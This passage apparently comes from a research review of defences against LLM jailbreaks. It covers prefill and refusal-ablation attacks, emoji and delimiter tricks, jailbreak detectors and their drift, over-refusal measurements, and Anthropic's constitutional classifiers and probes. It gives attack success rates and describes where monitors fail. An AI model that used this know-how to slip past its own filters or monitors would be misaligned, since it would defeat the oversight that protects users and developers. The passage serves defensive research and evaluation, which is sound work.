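| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

Abliteration produced the high figures in this table. Adding a prefill raised the success rate by at most 9 percentage points on the defended models. Prefilling had a larger effect on a smaller model with SEAM, where abliteration alone succeeded on 41% of requests from a third test set and the two attacks together succeeded on 80%.

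The abliteration figures also depend on many tries, because Kuo and colleagues tested up to 96 versions of the edit on every request and counted a success if any worked. With a single version, chosen in advance on other requests, the rate for SEAM was 84% on AdvBench but only 8% on HarmBench. With ten such versions, it was at least 90% on both. The figures for TAR are less certain, because the paper gives its HarmBench rate under abliteration as 33% in one place and 77% in another. TAR's 29% rate without any attack is also an exception to the abstract's "under 10%".

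It is fair to test a defence against attacks it wasn't designed for, because a person with a downloaded model can choose any attack. Prefills and refusal ablation also take fewer resources than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same argument and also tests open-weight models with these two attacks. Kuo and colleagues tried adding refusal ablation to the training, an approach similar to fail-closed alignment, and report that this lowered the success rates of both attacks by 10% to 20%.

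### Why the results don't give a ranking

The table summarises how researchers tested the five ways of recovering from a compliant start.

| Method | Models and prefills tested | Prefill success, before and after | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Llama 2 7B; 5 to 40 tokens | 42–57% to 3–5% | Not in the prefill test | In a later study, harmless XSTest questions answered fell from 98% to 26% on Llama 3 8B, with no loss on two other models |
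| Examples in the prompt | Nine models; 6 tokens (AdvBench) | 18–95% to 0–63% | No, but some tests added other jailbreaks | Serious on most models |
| Backtracking | Four models up to 9B; harmful or partly harmful replies | 52–77% to 5–9% | Knew the defence but couldn't use its special tokens; the prefills were fixed | No figure in the main prefill comparison |
| Fail-closed alignment | Five models from 2B to 14B; 5 to 25 tokens | 50% to 22% on average | Not with prefills; three of the six prompt attacks did | XSTest questions answered fell by 6 to 26 points on four models and rose by 2 on one |
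| J-Anchor | Four models up to about 8B; a fixed opening and 500 tokens | 54–94% to 0–12% | Not with prefills alone; a multi-turn attack did | XSTest refusals rose by 0 to 4 points |

J-Anchor looks best in this table and fail-closed alignment worst, but they were tested with different openings, which can change a result greatly. Kuo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tested an undefended Llama 3.1 8B on requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, with the same classifier as judge, and each used one fixed opening for all requests. Without a prefill their results were similar, at 5% and 7% in one study and 6% and 10% in the other. With a prefill, Kuo and colleagues measured 10% and 11%, while Yang and colleagues measured 65% and 54%. A defence could therefore look excellent against Kuo and colleagues' opening only because that opening was weak.

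Over-refusal figures depend just as much on the judge. Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with a version of Zhang and colleagues' defence that uses a trained classifier to spot harm during the reply. According to their main judge, Gemma 4 refused 16.0% of the harmless XSTest questions with J-Anchor and 60.4% with the classifier defence. With a second judge, the figures were 15.6% and 12.8%. The ranking of the two defences reversed in this way between the two judges on all four models, although the differences were small on some.

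A fair comparison would run every defence on the same models with the same openings and judges, and would let the attacker search for new openings against each defence. It should also include harmless requests that come with a prefill, which J-Anchor's over-refusal tests left out. If a defence makes a model refuse such requests, developers who start a reply with "{" to get JSON are the people most likely to notice.

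## What input and output filters catch

If a model doesn't recover from a compliant start, the company that hosts it can still stop the answer with a filter. What the filter can catch depends on which text it reads. In the maths tutor example, an input filter would read the student's question and the instruction to begin with "The answer is", while an output filter would read the reply, "The answer is 408". Only the reply proves that the tutor broke the school's rule, though the prompt helps to explain why it did.

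### What each check has to work with

Text normalisation prepares text for the other checks by rewriting different versions of the same text in one standard form. An é, for example, can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent, and normalisation makes the two identical. Software can also replace emoji with their names. When Cui and colleagues turned the emoji in their prompts into words, the prompts became much less effective on GPT-4o but only somewhat less effective on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Automatic replacement would probably help less, because an emoji's official name often isn't the word the writer meant. The 🌾 that stood for wheat in the bread example, for instance, is officially named "sheaf of rice".

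Pattern matching searches for fixed strings or phrases. It suits imitated delimiters, because a model's structural marks form a short, known list, although safe encoding handles exact copies without blocking anyone. It works less well on ordinary language. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used it to help find universal jailbreaks, which work with almost any harmful question, among prompts that other researchers had collected as jailbreaks. A few key phrases matched 318 prompts, and a manual check confirmed 223 of them. When the researchers read the remaining 1,320 prompts, they found another 715. The phrases were right 70% of the time but found only 24% of the universal jailbreaks. In ordinary traffic, where jailbreaks are rare, a much smaller share of the matches would be right.

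An input classifier is a model trained on examples to judge a whole prompt, so it can recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. It has more difficulty when emoji replace words. Llama 3 8B recognised the harm in fewer than half of Cui and colleagues' emoji requests, so a small classifier might miss many of them.

An output classifier judges the reply, so it doesn't have to recognise the technique that produced it. In Struppek and colleagues' prefill experiment, for example, the two guard models that judged the answers never saw the prefill. A host that used these models as output filters would, by definition, have caught every success the researchers counted, but not the harmful answers that the models missed.

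Some replies make sense only alongside the prompt. By itself, "408" could be a page number, but after "What is 17 × 24?" it is the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "exchange classifier" for a filter that reads both the prompt and the reply. It first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, it checks the reply together with the prompt every few tokens, and it can stop the reply partway.

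| Device | What a check on the prompt has | What a check on the reply has |
|---|---|---|
| Requested opening | The request and the instruction about the first words | The answer, whatever its first words |
| Prefill | The request, but the prefill only if the service passes it on | The answer that follows the prefill |
| Emoji as an answer label | The request and the instruction to use labels | Both answers, if it keeps reading after a refusal |
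| Emoji in place of words | The request, in a form it has to interpret | Often the meaning in plain words; otherwise it needs the prompt too |
| Delimiter imitation | The imitated marks, which pattern matching can find | The answer, but not the marks that led to it |

An exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, has the most evidence for detecting all of these devices. Checking the prompt can still prevent the model from generating an answer that the service would have to block.

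### Keeping up with popular templates

A detector that learns the wording of known jailbreaks can go out of date as new ones become popular. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. A version of Developer Mode was the most popular prompt on the website JailbreakChat on 9 June, and other templates became popular at other times.

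The researchers had no record of how often people used each template, so they estimated it from votes on the site. They drew ten prompts for each day. Each draw was equally likely to be based on total votes, as a newcomer's choice might be, or on how quickly templates were gaining votes, as an experienced user's might be. They combined each template with a different harmful question so that a detector could not rely on memorising the questions.

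They then trained a small Llama model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for new prompts almost eliminated this rise, even without new human labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at two false alarm rates.

| Training | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
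|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, caught 86.9% at 1% false alarms.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if the detector is already good and the attacks change slowly. When the researchers started with one week of human labels instead of a month, they could not get the detector's false alarm rate down to 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, the detector caught 97.3% of the jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when they used human labels throughout.

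The dataset may also make jailbreaks seem to change more slowly than they did. Only 76 templates account for about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, so many test prompts probably repeat a template from the training data with a new question. About half of the draws follow total votes, which favours older templates. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Their results are good evidence that a filter can keep up with people who copy popular prompts, but weak evidence about whether it would catch a new prompt written to evade it.

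The detector did much worse on attacks that were not in the dataset. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two such automated jailbreak methods, and it caught only 10% of the prompts that led to harmful replies for one method and 14% for the other.

They therefore built another system that tests a prompt's effect instead of its wording. If a reply looks harmful, a language model separates the jailbreak template from the question. The system then puts ten other harmful questions into the template and sends them to a small model. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the template a universal jailbreak. This system caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks.

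On the main dataset, the system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with 1% false alarms. Some false alarms came from harmless prompts with words such as "wound" or "abuse". The system needs a harmful reply to start from and ten more replies to test the template, so it is better suited to finding new jailbreaks for analysts than to checking every message. Analysts could add the jailbreaks it finds to the faster detector's training data.

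### Recognising an attack without naming it

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model detects jailbreaks better when given a list of known techniques. They had 48 students attack a small Italian model in 1,364 conversations. They then gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful attacks and asked it whether the user was attempting a jailbreak.

GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks without the list and 78.0% with it. The list helped in 13 cases and hurt in two. If it made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

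GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. On average, it identified only 22% of the broad technique families that the researchers had found in a conversation, or 26% with the list. A filter that acted only when it could name the technique would therefore miss many attacks that it could otherwise recognise.

One of the techniques, "prefix injection", includes asking the model to begin its response with set words. Conversations that used it succeeded 31.1% of the time, compared with 13.6% for all conversations. But the students often combined it with other techniques, and some tasks were much easier than others, so the set opening may not be the cause of the higher success rate.

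The detection test included no harmless conversations, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The list could have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, including harmless ones. Giarrusso and colleagues consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm only blocks a harmless prompt. Piet and colleagues instead aim mainly for a very low false alarm rate, because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks.

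### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are hostile. A format detector looks for unusual layouts, catches 95% of the hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 95 hostile prompts and flags 9,999 harmless ones. Of its 10,094 alarms, fewer than 1% are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = d·h / (d·h + f·(1 − h))

where d is the detection rate, h is the share of prompts that are hostile and f is the rate of false alarms. A perfect detection rate would hardly help here, because it would add only five correct alarms. If f fell to 0.1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and 8.7% of all alarms would be right. The result also depends heavily on h. If one prompt in 100 were hostile, the original detector would be right about half the time.

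An emoji or an odd layout is therefore a poor reason to block a prompt. Suppose 20 of the 100 hostile prompts contain an emoji, and so do 5% of the harmless ones (both numbers are invented). A rule against emoji would block 49,995 harmless prompts to stop 20 hostile ones. A prompt with an emoji would still have only about a 4 in 10,000 chance of being hostile, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all prompts. Ordinary users also often ask for JSON, headings or a set first sentence.

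A service can still use format to decide which text to send to a more accurate classifier, which can judge whether the content is harmful. A false alarm from the format check then uses a little extra computation, and the user doesn't notice it.

### Anthropic's classifiers in deployment

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for filters that work in such stages. It calls them constitutional classifiers because their training examples are based on a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content. The versions in its two papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they could let through a harmful answer on another subject.

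The first generation of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

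Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for the next generation of filters. They recruited people to look for strategies that got detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. A strategy counted as a serious flaw if it worked on at least six questions and each answer met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The table shows costs relative to separate checks.

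| Design | Computing cost | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and clear. The evidence on security is weaker because testers found so few flaws. If the last design were no stronger than separate checks, testers would find 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The two designs also protected different models, and their tests used partly different questions and rewards. Still, testers found four strategies that worked on all eight questions against the separate checks, but none against the last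 design in about 1,700 hours of trying.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the version with separate checks had a rate of 0.073% in the new comparison, and the drop from that rate is only about a third.

### How the probe handles an agreeable opening

The last design is cheap because its first stage reuses numbers that the model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies the model's activations at each token by learned weights and adds the results to give a score z. The estimated probability of harm is

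P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A separate classifier has to process the whole text again. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token and even a small classifier about 8 billion.

Training averages the filter's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't decide the result. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which means a 20% probability of harm. On its own, the high-scoring token would have given more than 99.9%.

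The opening of a reply creates a difficulty for training. "Sure, here is" can begin a bread recipe or a harmful answer, but the training label applies to the whole exchange. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of such an opening in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position t a weight in training of

weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where z_t is the average score at that position and s runs over all positions. If the opening of a harmful answer scores −4 and a later passage scores 4, the later passage gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The probe can rate the opening as harmless and still learn to recognise the harmful part. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any passage that scores too high, so training strongly discourages false alarms. This suits jailbreaks that set the first words, because the probe doesn't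 have to treat an agreeable opening as evidence of harm.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's internal activations still indicate harm while it writes a harmful answer, so a probe could detect this and stop the reply even after a prefill.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it doesn't make the final decision alone. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them is more accurate than using either alone.

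In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the classifier for a second check, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%). If 100 of the million were hostile and the system caught 95, about 19% of its flags would be correct, compared with less than 1% for the format detector. The real share is unknown because the flag rate doesn't show how many exchanges were harmful. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computation.

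### Wider filters on newer models

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning that they deliberately also block requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter may then reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass these safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one.

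For biology, by contrast, Anthropic started with a very broad classifier so that it could release the model sooner, then rewrote the constitution to specify the allowed harmless uses in more detail, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the update reduced biology blocks by about 85%. This figure is relative, so if the old filter had blocked 2% of harmless biology questions, for example, the new one might still block 0.3%, several times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured across all traffic.

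Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model's filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to block a request than those on Claude Opus 5. It also reports that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category. These results don't separate requested openings, emoji or imitated delimiters from other techniques, so they don't show which of these the filters stop most reliably.

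### Mistakes by guard models and missing filters

Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025, *Emoji Attack*) and Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026, *When Refusal Looks Safe*) found that the surface form of a text can mislead guard models. Feng and colleagues also developed a fix that cut one group of these errors by about 79% without retraining the models and with little change in their normal accuracy. A developer should therefore test a guard model on harmful and harmless content, each in several formats, before relying on it.

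Filters also protect only the service that runs them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic can offer the same model in these two ways because it controls the servers. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add similar filters to its service, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.
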